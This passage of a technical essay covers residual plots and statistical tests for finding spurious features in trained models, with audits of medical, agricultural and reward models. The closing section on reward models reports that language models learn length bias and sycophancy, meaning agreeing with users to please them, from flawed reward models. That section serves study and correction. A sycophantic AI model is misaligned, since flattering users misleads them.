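∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x².

Here u is the fluid's velocity and ν is its viscosity. Let A be the left side of the equation and B the second derivative on the right, so that the equation residual is A − νB. The audit calculates A and B from the network's output at 10,000 points and finds the value of ν that makes the residual smallest:

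ν̂ = ΣAB / ΣB².

This is the slope of a least-squares line through the origin on a plot of A against B. An accurately trained network satisfies the equation it was given, so the slope should be close to the coefficient used in training. The auditor compares the slope with the documented coefficient.

To judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, McShannon and Dietrich divide the points into 64 regions and repeat the calculation 400 times on random selections of regions. They flag the network if ν̂ differs from the documented value by more than 2.576 standard errors. They test the audit after a practical amount of training and again after longer training with a more precise method.

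| Error in the coefficient | Flagged after practical training | Flagged after longer training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 300 | 0 of 30 |
| 1% | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 2% | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 3% | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |

After practical training, the audit flagged every network with an error of 2% or more and falsely flagged 1% of the correct ones. The zero in the last column comes from only 30 networks, so the true false-alarm rate there could be as high as 10%.

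Plotting prediction errors would have been much less sensitive. Correct networks differed from each other because of random variation in training, and even when the viscosity was wrong by 50%, the practically trained networks differed from correct ones by only 0.79 times that amount. After longer training the ratio was 1.49, and the two groups still overlapped. An analyst with one network's prediction residuals could easily have mistaken a large error in the physics for ordinary training error.

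The training loss, which combines the squared equation and boundary residuals, was no better as a guide. For fluid in a box with a moving lid, networks with the wrong viscosity sometimes had a lower loss than correct ones. After 25,000 training steps, the loss was 0.0063 for networks whose viscosity was a third too low, compared with 0.0075 for correct ones. McShannon and Dietrich explain this as an effect of scale, since a lower viscosity shrinks one of the terms in the equation. They recommend reporting a normalized residual instead,

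ρ = Σ(A − ν̂B)² / ΣA²,

which is the share of A that B can't account for. In their comparison of these networks, it was never lower for the wrong viscosity. It also indicates how far to trust the estimate of the coefficient. In the fluid example, the velocity jumps abruptly at the corners of the lid, which no smooth network can reproduce. Smoothing the lid's velocity near the corners cut ρ by a factor of nine and reduced the error in the recovered coefficient from 11.9% to 0.085%.

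The audit detects disagreements between the network and its documentation, so it can miss an error that affects both. McShannon and Dietrich demonstrate this with an equation whose solutions can become infinitely steep in a finite time. The equation has smooth solutions only when a rate it contains takes certain values, such as 1.18078. The designer also uses this rate in the network's architecture to set how quickly the solution fades at large distances.

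When only the equation had the wrong rate, the estimate moved about 45% of the way from the correct rate to the wrong one. The normalized residual was more sensitive and detected an error of 0.2%, but the auditor needs correctly built networks for comparison. When both the equation and the architecture had the same wrong rate, neither measure detected errors of up to 2%. The network matched its documentation and had a normal residual, but it approximated a smooth solution that isn't expected to exist. More precise training might reveal the problem, but the experiments did not test this.

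### A planted feature with its sign reversed

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* plants a spurious feature directly. Two independent variables, U and Z, each have a variance of 1 and determine the outcome:

Y = 2U + Z + noise.

The model's inputs are X₁ = U + noise and X₂ = sZ + noise, where s is 1 in training and −1 in testing. It does not receive U or Z directly. Changing s reverses the relationship between X₂ and Z, but not the effect of Z on the outcome. An ordinary regression on X₁ and X₂ had a test error about 18 times its training error, and a larger training set didn't lower the ratio. An adjusted model that also received Z had a test error only 1.06 times its training error.

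The equations also determine what residual plots would show. If each noise term has a variance of 0.04, as in the grower's example, the ordinary model's error rises by a factor of 17.6, close to the reported figure. The table shows the mean squared error and the residual slopes for this case.

| | Ordinary model, training | Ordinary model, reversed | Adjusted model, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.23 | 4.08 | 0.19 |
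| Slope against U | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Slope against Z | 0.04 | 1.96 | 0 |

On held-out training data, the ordinary model's residuals have a steeper slope against U than against Z. An analyst who took the steeper slope as a sign of a spurious feature would wrongly suspect X₁, the dependable input. The slope against U is steeper only because U has twice the effect on the outcome, so the same measurement noise leaves twice as much of that effect in the residuals. After the reversal, only the slope against Z changes, by the same amount as the grower's slope against dose did.

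The comparison between the two models favors the adjusted model, because it receives Z, one of the true causes of the outcome. An analyst who had measured Z would probably have included it anyway. Without Z, the safe choice is to use X₁ alone, which gives a mean squared error of 1.19 both before and after the sign reverses. That is about five times the ordinary model's error in training, but less than a third of its error after the reversal.

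## How reliably residual patterns are detected

In the simulations above, the equations determine the exact slope of the residuals. With real data, an analyst has to estimate the slope from a limited number of cases, and may miss a real pattern or mistake random variation for one. How often these errors happen depends mostly on the sample size, but also on who or what reads the plot.

### Sample size

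The residuals of the pot-number model have a slope of 0.038 against dose and a standard deviation of 0.28. Since dose has a variance of 1, the standard error of the estimated slope for n pots is about 0.28/√n. Analysts usually treat a slope as real if it is at least two standard errors from zero, which here requires

n ≈ (2 × 0.2775 / 0.0385)² ≈ 210.

Even with 210 pots, the grower would miss the slope about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. The grower would need about 410 pots to detect it 80% of the time.

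The table shows roughly how many pots the grower needs for an 80% chance of detection. This count rises steeply as the pot numbers follow the dose more closely. The last column gives the slope after someone reverses the pot numbers.

| Variance of the numbering error | Slope against dose | Pots needed, plain plot | Pots needed, added-variable plot | Slope after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 45 | 8 | 1.80 |
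| 0.04 | 0.038 | 410 | 15 | 1.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 4,000 | 40 | 1.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 320,000 | 320 | 2.00 |

When the variance v is small, the plain plot needs a number of pots proportional to 1/v², while the added-variable plot needs a number proportional to 1/v. The added-variable plot should therefore be the default whenever the model's inputs don't include the causal variable.

These numbers apply when the grower tests one variable, chosen in advance. If an analyst tests 20 independent variables at the 5% level, a correct model will produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 variables, the slope then has to be about 3 standard errors from zero, and the plain plot needs about 780 pots instead of 410. With 100 variables it needs about 970. The number of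 pots grows much more slowly than the number of variables, so testing every plausible cause is fairly practical. The analyst does have to count all the tests, and looking through 20 plots to report the most striking one counts as 20.

With a sample as large as 320,000 cases, by contrast, a slope of 0.001 is detectable. Few trained models are that accurate, so nearly all would fail. The size of the slope doesn't show whether a spurious feature or something harmless caused it.

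### Picking the real plot from a lineup

People often see patterns in random scatter. The *lineup protocol* guards against this by hiding the real residual plot among simulated ones, usually 19, that show what the residuals could look like if the model were correct. An observer who has not seen the data picks the plot that looks most different. If the model is correct, the real plot is no different from the others, so with 19 simulated plots, rejecting the model when the observer picks the real one has a false-alarm rate of 1/20, or 5%. With several observers, the analyst can calculate a p-value from how many pick the real plot.

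For a linear regression, the analyst can simulate residuals by drawing random normal numbers, regressing them on the model's inputs, and rescaling the residuals from that regression to match the size of the real ones. For any other model, shuffling the held-out residuals among the cases works if the residuals should be independent of the causal variable. But shuffling also removes any change in spread across that variable, so an observer might pick out the real plot because its spread changes, even though its average is flat.

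*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared lineups with conventional tests. In the study, 443 people recruited online made 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups. The real plots came from simulated regressions that either left out a curve or had noise whose spread changed. The conventional test for missing curves was RESET, which adds powers of the model's predictions to the regression and tests whether they improve the fit. The test for changing spread was Breusch–Pagan, which checks whether the squared residuals depend on the inputs.

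In the main comparison, RESET rejected 69% of the models with a missing curve, while the lineups rejected 32%. For changing spread, the conventional test rejected 76% and the lineups 56%. The lineups rejected only one model that the conventional tests had accepted, but they had the advantage that nobody had to specify a pattern in advance. With its usual settings, RESET tests only low powers, so it was much worse at finding a curve with many turns than a simple one.

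Li and colleagues conclude that conventional tests are too sensitive because they reject models for defects too small to matter. This is reasonable if the model will only be used on similar data, but it is a weak argument when the goal is to find spurious features, because the most damaging ones leave the smallest slopes. In a lineup of the grower's plot with 210 pots, even an observer who could measure every slope exactly would pick the real plot only about 45% of the time.

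The experiment also didn't include slopes like the grower's, because the plots had the model's predictions on the horizontal axis and least squares removes any straight slope against them. Li and colleagues summarize earlier lineup experiments that provide some relevant evidence. People judging whether a single variable belonged in a regression did about as well as a standard t-test, and much better when contaminated data violated the test's assumptions.

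### Neural networks that read residual plots

Lineups take too much human effort for routine use, so the same research group trained a neural network to replace the observers (*Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models*, 2024). The group simulated 80,000 residual plots from linear regressions with missing curves, changing spread, non-normal noise, or combinations of these. Because they knew how each dataset was generated, they could calculate how far the distribution of its residuals was from that of a correct model. The network learned to estimate this distance from an image of only 32 by 32 pixels, the number of cases, and four summary statistics.

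On 8,000 new plots, the distance estimates were off by about 0.43 on average, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 7. They were least accurate for correct models, whose true distance is zero but whose plots can look irregular by chance. The software therefore compares the real plot's score with the scores of a set of simulated plots, and rejects the model if the real plot's score is unusually high, rather than using a fixed cutoff.

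Comparing the residual plot with simulated plots can prevent false alarms. In one example, the inputs of a correct model had a skewed distribution, which gave the residual plot a triangular shape. The Breusch–Pagan test rejected the model (p = 0.046). The network did not, because the simulated plots had the same triangular shape.

The group also ran the network on plots from the human experiment. Its decisions matched people's for 67% of the plots with a missing curve and 68% of those with changing spread. They matched the results of the conventional tests more often, for 80% and 86% of the plots respectively. The network was less sensitive than those tests but more sensitive than people.

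*Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2026) introduces software for running the network. By default, autovi compares the real plot with 100 simulated ones. It also refits the model to 100 resampled versions of the data to check whether the result depends on a few cases. In an example that predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed, the real plot scores 3.16 and the simulated plots average 1.27, with a p-value of 0.04.

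The package can handle other kinds of models if the analyst replaces some of its parts. Li and colleagues show this with a Poisson regression, a model for counts, that omitted a squared term. The network detected the resulting U shape. They warn that this works only if a correct model's plot looks like that of a correct linear regression, with points scattered evenly around zero. Otherwise, they recommend training a new network.

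A more basic limitation for finding spurious features is that the network was trained only on plots of residuals against predictions. None of these plots had an overall straight slope, for the same reason as in the human experiment. The network's accuracy on a plot like the grower's is therefore unknown, and an ordinary test of the slope is safer.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

When the outcome is yes or no, a plot of individual residuals is almost useless. Suppose a model predicts the probability p that a patient will die. The residual is 1 − p if the patient dies and −p otherwise, so the plot always has one band of points above zero and another below it, whether or not the model is right.

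The usual solution is to bin the cases by the causal variable and plot the average residual in each bin. This takes many cases. If the model predicts a risk of 30% for everyone in a bin and the true risk is 35%, the bin needs about 340 patients for the difference to reach two standard errors. Ten such bins would need 3,400. Wider bins need fewer patients in total but can hide a curve or step by averaging over it.

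Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, extend binning to two variables at once. Their test, DeepGOF-1, is for logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It works as follows:

1. Choose the two variables with the largest estimated effects, and divide the cases into six equal groups by each. This gives a 6 × 6 map.
2. In each cell, add up the residuals and divide by their expected standard deviation, √Σp(1 − p). If the model is right, the result is approximately a standard normal variable.
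3. Score the map with a small neural network, which Ebrahim and colleagues trained once on simulated errors.
4. Simulate 199 sets of outcomes from the fitted model, refit the model to each, and score the resulting maps.
5. Calculate the p-value from the rank of the real score among the simulated ones.

The pattern on the residual map depends on what the model gets wrong. If the model leaves out the square of a variable, the map has parallel stripes, because the predictions are too high at both ends of the variable's range and too low in the middle, or the reverse. If it leaves out an interaction, where the effect of one variable depends on another, the residuals in diagonally opposite corners have the same sign. An error confined to one region appears as a bump.

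The false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5%, ranging from 3.9% to 5.9% across 20 combinations of sample size and design, with 1,000 datasets each. Detection depended heavily on the size of the omitted term. The table shows results from a simulation with ten variables, two of which were involved in the error. For comparison, it includes the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups cases by predicted risk.

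| Omitted term | Coefficient | DeepGOF-1, 200 cases | DeepGOF-1, 500 cases | Hosmer–Lemeshow, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.3 | 8% | 15% | 9% |
| Interaction | 0.5 | 17% | 38% | 16% |
| Interaction | 0.8 | 35% | 83% | 39% |
| Square | 0.3 | 14% | 36% | 12% |
| Square | 0.5 | 40% | 81% | 31% |
| Square | 0.8 | 78% | 99.9% | 59% |

With 200 cases, the test was hardly more likely to detect the weakest interaction than to raise a false alarm. This simulation also suited the method, because the two variables involved in the error had the largest effects. On a published benchmark, the *projection test*, which looks for patterns along every direction in the space of inputs, detected 73% of the errors. DeepGOF-1, with networks trained for each setting, detected 64%, and Hosmer–Lemeshow detected 52%. The general-purpose network in the released software did slightly worse than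 those trained for each setting.

Plotting residuals against one variable at a time can miss interactions. In another simulation, Ebrahim and colleagues left an interaction between two of five independent variables out of the model. Its effect on the residuals cancels out when averaged over either variable, so both residual curves are flat. Two methods that examine single variables rejected the model in only 7% and 13% of the datasets. A version of DeepGOF-1 that checks every pair of variables rejected it in 86%, and usually identified the right pair. It accounts for multiple testing by taking the largest score over all pairs, both in the real data and in each simulated dataset. But when the model missed a curve in a single variable, the better of the two simpler methods located the error in 95% of the datasets, compared with 14% for the pairwise map.

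The standard version of DeepGOF-1 can also miss a variable whose effect is purely U-shaped. Such a variable has almost no linear effect, so the method rarely chooses it for the map. No version can detect errors that cancel out within every cell. In samples of 50, a single misplaced decimal point raised the false-alarm rate to about 12%.

Whether a residual plot reveals a pattern can depend on the variable on its horizontal axis. Ebrahim and colleagues used data from 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients to fit a logistic regression that predicted death in hospital, with a linear term for each variable. When they grouped patients by predicted risk, observed and predicted mortality differed by less than 3 percentage points in every group. When they grouped the same patients by blood pressure, mortality was more than 4 percentage points higher than predicted in both the lowest and highest groups.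 These excess deaths occurred among patients with ordinary predicted risks, so they had averaged out in the risk groups. Adding a curved term for blood pressure removed the pattern and raised the predicted risk for an otherwise typical patient with very low pressure from 29% to 36%.

DeepGOF-1 can also check any finished model on new cases without refitting it, if the model outputs probabilities. On data from the training distribution, though, the map has the same limitation as any other residual plot.

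### Formal tests and an impossibility result

*Cumulative residuals* don't require choosing bins. The analyst sorts the cases by the causal variable and keeps a running total of the residuals. If the model is right, the total fluctuates around zero. For the pot-number model, it tends to fall until the average dose and then climb back, because the residuals are mostly negative at low doses and positive at high ones. The test compares the total's largest departure from zero with departures in simulated data. Cumulative residuals were among the single-variable methods that nearly always missed the interaction.

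Other tests check for conditional dependence, such as whether dose still helps to predict growth once we know the pot number. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) propose a test that works much like the added-variable plot. The analyst predicts growth and dose separately from pot number, using any regression method, and multiplies the two residuals for each pot. The *generalised covariance measure* is the average of these products divided by its standard error. If growth and dose are independent given the pot number, this measure approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

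The false-alarm rate is close to the intended one if both regressions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. If both regressions miss the same curve, the curve remains in both sets of residuals and creates a false correlation. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) finds a similar weakness in a popular family of tests based on kernels, which measure similarity between cases. In these tests, the difficulty comes from estimating how each variable depends on the one held fixed.

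The measure can also miss real dependence. If extra fertiliser helps half the plants and harms the other half equally, the products average zero. Testing the residuals for full independence would find more kinds of dependence but would also raise false alarms. For example, if growth and dose both vary more at high pot numbers, their residuals are large in the same pots even when one has no effect on the other.

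No test for residual patterns works in general. Shah and Peters prove that if a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution with conditional independence, the test detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting 5% of models at random.

The reason is that a continuous variable can hide information in its later decimal places. Suppose the rescaled pot numbers contained the exact dose, starting at the twentieth decimal place. Growth and dose would then be independent given the pot number, since the number would determine the dose. But data from this bench would look like data from an ordinary bench, where growth and dose are dependent given the pot number. A test that detects the dependence on the ordinary bench must therefore raise false alarms on this one.

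Most practical tests only guarantee something weaker, that for each distribution the false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5% or below as the sample grows. Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that for any test with this weaker guarantee, there is still some dependent distribution it detects barely more than 5% of the time, even in very large samples. But Sutherland also constructs a test that detects every kind of dependence more than 5% of the time, and almost always detects dependence above a chosen strength if the sample is large enough.

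These results matter less if the analyst knows something about the data. If the variable held fixed has only a few values, the analyst can test for independence separately at each value. Tests can also work if the relation between the other variables changes smoothly with the one held fixed, or if the analyst knows how one of the other variables was assigned. For example, a grower who assigns doses at random knows exactly how they relate to the pot numbers. The theorem does not apply to testing whether the residuals are independent of dose when no other variable is held fixed, because shuffling the residuals gives a valid test at any sample size.

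### Language models as plot readers

Analysts increasingly ask language models to make and interpret plots. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, tested whether the models describe what a plot shows. They secretly altered well-known datasets. In a dataset about cars, for example, they reversed the horsepower values so that fuel efficiency appeared to rise with horsepower. Three leading models of the time plotted the altered data and still reported that efficiency falls as horsepower increases.

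Couch and Altman also invented datasets whose variable names suggested a familiar relation. In one, exam scores were unrelated to study time, except for a jump among students who studied 20 to 25 hours a week. The models described such plots correctly only 50–65% of the time. With neutral variable names, they scored 67–85%, so expectations raised by the names seem to have caused many of the errors.

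*LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports that the best score on the altered datasets rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Most of Fable 5's failures occurred when a safety filter passed the request to an older model, so Fable 5 would probably have scored higher without the filter.

Subtle patterns remained difficult for models. The software company Posit (2026) built a harder test from realistic data-analysis sessions in which plots showed signs of problems such as stuck sensors, mixed units or filled-in values. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16% in July 2026. They usually noticed the same kinds of problems when the signs were slightly more obvious. Scores may have improved since then, as they quickly did on the easier test.

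Neither test used residual plots, but a faint slope like the grower's is probably closer to the harder test. Posit also found that models were much less likely to notice a problem when they had added a fitted line to the plot. The smooth curve that helps an analyst estimate m(c) could therefore distract a language model from outliers or separate groups of points. It is safer to have the model examine the points before adding the curve, and to have it calculate the slope and standard error instead of judging them from the image. Hiding the variable names may also help, since Couch and Altman found that models interpreted plots reliably when they couldn't see the earlier conversation and were told to ignore the axis labels.

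## Audits of medical, agricultural and reward models

An auditor of a model built for real use has to argue that a variable is a cause, because there are no simulation equations to specify the causes. Sometimes the outcome is also open to argument, because the training data records a proxy for the quantity people care about. The best-known audit of a medical algorithm dealt with such a proxy.

### A risk score trained on the wrong outcome

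Many American health systems use commercial software to decide which patients should get extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used product, using about 100,000 yearly risk scores. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the care programme, and those above the 55th could be referred to it.

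The audit's main figure plots the number of active chronic conditions against the risk score, with one curve for each race. Black patients were sicker than White patients at any given score, whereas the two curves would coincide if the score measured how much care people need. In the very high-risk group, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

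The gap arose because the developers had trained the program to predict the cost of care, not illness. Less money is spent on care for Black patients than for equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to treatment. The program predicted costs accurately for both groups, as slides from SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias* show, so a plot of its residuals against race would have shown almost no pattern.

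A model can predict costs without racial bias and still underestimate Black patients' need for care. Let N be a patient's need, in units of money, and suppose that care costs N for White patients and N − d for equally sick Black patients. If the model is right about costs, patients with a score of s cost s on average, whatever their race. Their average need is then s if they are White and s + d if they are Black. The cost residuals average zero in both groups, so checking the model against its training label can't reveal that it has learned to predict cost rather than need.

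Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then trained a new version on a label that combined cost with health. This reduced bias by 84% according to HealthExec, and by 86% according to Chicago Booth.

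*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to that centre, but other algorithms could behave differently. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, in which case the true gap would be larger than the plot shows.

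The plot also can't show why costs differ. In an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus attribute the difference to systemic racism. They add that many causal models can produce the same dataset, so choosing between them takes experiments and expert knowledge.

Some newer work looks for such problems in the data instead of the finished model. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose AEquity, a metric based on learning curves, which show how a model's performance changes as it gets more data. The closest recent equivalent of a residual plot is the 2026 audit by Ebrahim and colleagues, which found excess deaths among patients with very low or high blood pressure. Adding a curved term was enough to fix that model because its label, death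 in hospital, was the outcome of interest.

### A hip-fracture model that relied on hospital routines

An image contains information about more than the patient's body. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York health system to predict whether each X-ray showed a fracture. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

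The fracture model had an AUC of 0.78. But similar models predicted which scanner had taken the image (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). These facts help to predict fractures because hospitals treat patients differently when they suspect a broken hip. A model that used only hospital variables had an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve it.

To find out what the fracture model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test data. For each of the 207 test images with a fracture, they chose an image without one from a patient who was as similar as possible. They repeated this several times, matching patients on more variables each time.

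| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.78 |
| One random control for each fracture | 0.77 |
| Controls matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Controls matched by all patient variables, including falls and pain | 0.67 |
| Controls matched by patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last row, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may not have been able to detect fractures at all. Matching only by age and sex would not have revealed this.

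A residual plot would probably have missed the model's reliance on the scanner too. The scanner can be identified almost perfectly from the image, so it is in effect one of the model's inputs, and a well-fitted model has residuals that are flat when plotted against any of its inputs. Matching works because it makes fractures equally common in the test data for every scanner and type of patient. Knowing the scanner then no longer helps predict a fracture, but a visible break in the bone still does.

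Badgeley and colleagues applied the same procedure to an Australian model by Gale and colleagues, whose AUC stayed at 0.99. This was an easier test because they had fewer variables to match in the Australian data, but the Australian model also had plausible advantages. Its developers had twice as many training images, with fractures in 12% instead of 3%. They also trained a separate network to crop each image to the hip joint, which removed much of the background, and kept the cropped image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

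The New York model had 572 training images with fractures, each shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels and summarized by ten numbers. Software had inferred the fracture labels from doctors' notes. A better model trained on the same patients might have learned to detect fractures, so the audit is evidence against this model, not against the whole approach. The audit also doesn't identify which hospital variable mattered most, because its final step matched all of them together.

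A doctor who uses such a model could count the same evidence twice. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen may treat the model's score as independent evidence, although the score partly reflects the fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

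### Cauliflowers and the date of the photograph

*Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) examines models that predict from a drone photograph whether a cauliflower will be ready to harvest within three days. Head diameter is easy to defend as the causal variable, because farmers use it to judge readiness. The leaves usually hide the head from the camera, so a model might instead learn that plants photographed later in the season, or in sunshine, tend to be ready.

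The study uses a test from Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*. Under this test, a feature is relevant to the model if the model's prediction still depends on it among cases with the same true label.

Reimers and colleagues demonstrated the test on noisy images of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns appear in every box and in no cross, so any one of them could distinguish the two. They trained a network that could learn only one of these patterns. Its output correlated almost perfectly with the presence of all seven (R² of at least 0.978), because all seven correlate with the label. Among images with the same label, only the pattern the network had learned was still related to its output. The p-value was below 0.001 for that pattern and at least 0.38 for the other six.

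The Reimers test differs from a residual plot mainly because it holds the outcome fixed. At a fixed outcome, testing the prediction is the same as testing the residual. A residual plot averages over all outcomes, so errors on ready plants can cancel errors on unready ones. The desired result is also different. A good model has a flat residual curve against head diameter, but the Reimers test should show that its predictions depend on head diameter, because the model needs that information.

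The test assumes that only the true label influences both the feature and the prediction. The grower's data violate this assumption. The correct model, f = C, uses only the dose. Among plants with the same growth, the dose still varies a little because chance also affects growth, and the pot number varies with the dose. The correlation between prediction and pot number among these plants is 0.70, so the test would classify the pot number as relevant to a model that never receives it. This is defensible if "relevant" means that the feature contains information the model uses, but the result doesn't imply that the model would fail if someone renumbered the pots.

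Penzel and colleagues compared a base model, which was 72% accurate, with an adjusted version that reverses predictions judged unreliable and was 88% accurate. They used three statistical tests to check whether the models depended on each of eight features. Both models depended on cauliflower head diameter and image brightness, but only the base model depended significantly on the date. Neither depended on the plant's position in the field, its overall diameter or the amount of weeds. A network never trained on cauliflowers depended on none of the eight features.

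Penzel and colleagues then plotted each model's output against the relevant features, separately for ready and unready plants. Among unready plants, the scores rose with head diameter, as they should. They also rose when average brightness exceeded about 70, which looks like a bias from the weather on the days the plants were photographed. The adjusted model showed a smaller rise with brightness and a weaker trend with date. The researchers conclude that the adjustment reduced the bias.

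The result for the date may have a harmless explanation. An unready plant photographed in early September probably has a larger head than one photographed in late August, so a model that used only head size would give the later plant a higher score, and the test would detect a dependence on the date. The result for brightness has the same problem, because brightness varied with the date. Comparing plants with the same label and head diameter would be a better check, though the study had only 194 test images to divide into such groups.

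Penzel and colleagues warn that their plots don't show how changing one feature alone would affect a prediction. They also had no photographs from another season, which would be the natural test because the link between date and readiness depends on when the farmer plants.

### Plotting the errors of a reward model

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers during training. To build one, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt, record which they prefer, and fit a model that scores preferred answers higher. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If the reward model has learned to favour length, the language model will learn to write long answers.

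Scores have no natural unit, so an auditor first has to convert them into something comparable with human judgements. The standard assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. The auditor can compare p with the share of people who actually chose A. It is convenient to reverse the sign of the residual here and plot the model's prediction minus the human judgement, so that points above zero represent answers the model overrates. The horizontal axis could be the difference in length between A and B. Because each judgement is a yes-or-no choice, the auditor has to average many pairs in each bin.

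Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score for every 100 words, whatever their quality. If two answers are equally good but A is 200 words longer, A scores 1 point higher, and the predicted probability p that people prefer A is 73%. People who judge only quality choose A half the time, so the model overestimates this probability by 23 percentage points.

The same plot works for style, such as the number of bullet points or how agreeable the tone is. Correctness is a cause of quality, so its plot has to be read differently. If prediction minus judgement falls as answers become more correct, the model gives correctness too little weight.

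The choice of judges matters as much as it did for the health-risk score. If the people who labelled the training data liked long answers and the reward model copies them accurately, residuals computed from their labels will have no slope against length. The auditor needs more careful judgements, such as those of experts who have checked the facts.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, review studies from 2023 and 2024 that documented length bias, along with *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users to please them. One early remedy was to adjust the scores after training. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how reward varies with length and corrects for it, using a smoothing method called LOWESS:

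1. For each answer, find a fixed share of the dataset that is closest to it in length.
2. Fit a straight line to the rewards of those answers, giving the closest ones the most weight. An answer halfway to the edge of the group has a weight of 0.67.
3. Use the line's value at that length as the expected reward.
4. Give less weight to answers whose rewards are far from the curve, and fit again, so that a few odd cases don't bend it.
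5. Subtract the expected reward from the actual one.

This method avoids the cost of collecting human judgements, but it can't separate bias from merit. Suppose rewards rise by 0.7 for every 100 words, with 0.5 due to bias and 0.2 due to longer answers tending to be better. The method removes all 0.7. Fitting the curve to reward minus human judgement, on the same scale, would remove only the 0.5, if the judgements were sound.

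Length is only one of many features a reward model could exploit. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* proposes PRISM, a method that trains the reward model to be insensitive to several such features at once, including length, tone and sycophancy.

### Removing dozens of features at once

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues carried out the largest recent audit of preference models. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people had received them, such as upvotes for jokes, acceptance of scientific papers and prizes for stories, and fine-tuned language models to predict these outcomes. They wanted to measure the share of human taste that written criteria don't capture, so they had to make sure that the models' accuracy didn't come from irrelevant features.

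Some of those features came from how the data were collected. In a contest for cartoon captions, the finalists' captions had curly quotation marks, while other entries had straight ones or none. A classifier could separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.996, which fell to 0.73 after a first attempt to standardize the punctuation. In a set of online posts, those that moderators had removed covered eleven months, while those they had kept covered only a few days for each forum, so a model could use references to current events to guess which posts had been removed.

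Spangher and colleagues looked for other nuisance features by scoring texts with their words scrambled. A feature that still predicts the outcome in scrambled text can't be measuring the quality of the writing. They also checked whether each feature still predicted the outcome among texts from the same period or on the same topic, and asked a language model whether the remaining features were related to quality. They tested the procedure by adding a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, and the procedure found the mark.

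Spangher and colleagues ended up with between 22 and 70 nuisance features per task. These included line breaks and very short paragraphs for stories, the position of the answer on the page for mathematics questions, and unidiomatic English and fashionable vocabulary for scientific papers. They then used a linear regression on all the nuisance features to predict each model's score, and subtracted the prediction from the score. They call the result a residual, but it is a corrected score rather than a prediction error.

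The nuisance features had explained 20–57% of the variance in the scores. The table shows how much the correction reduced performance on some tasks.

| Task | AUC before correction | AUC after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Upvotes for stories | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Acceptance of papers | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Finalists in the caption contest | 0.61 | 0.52 |

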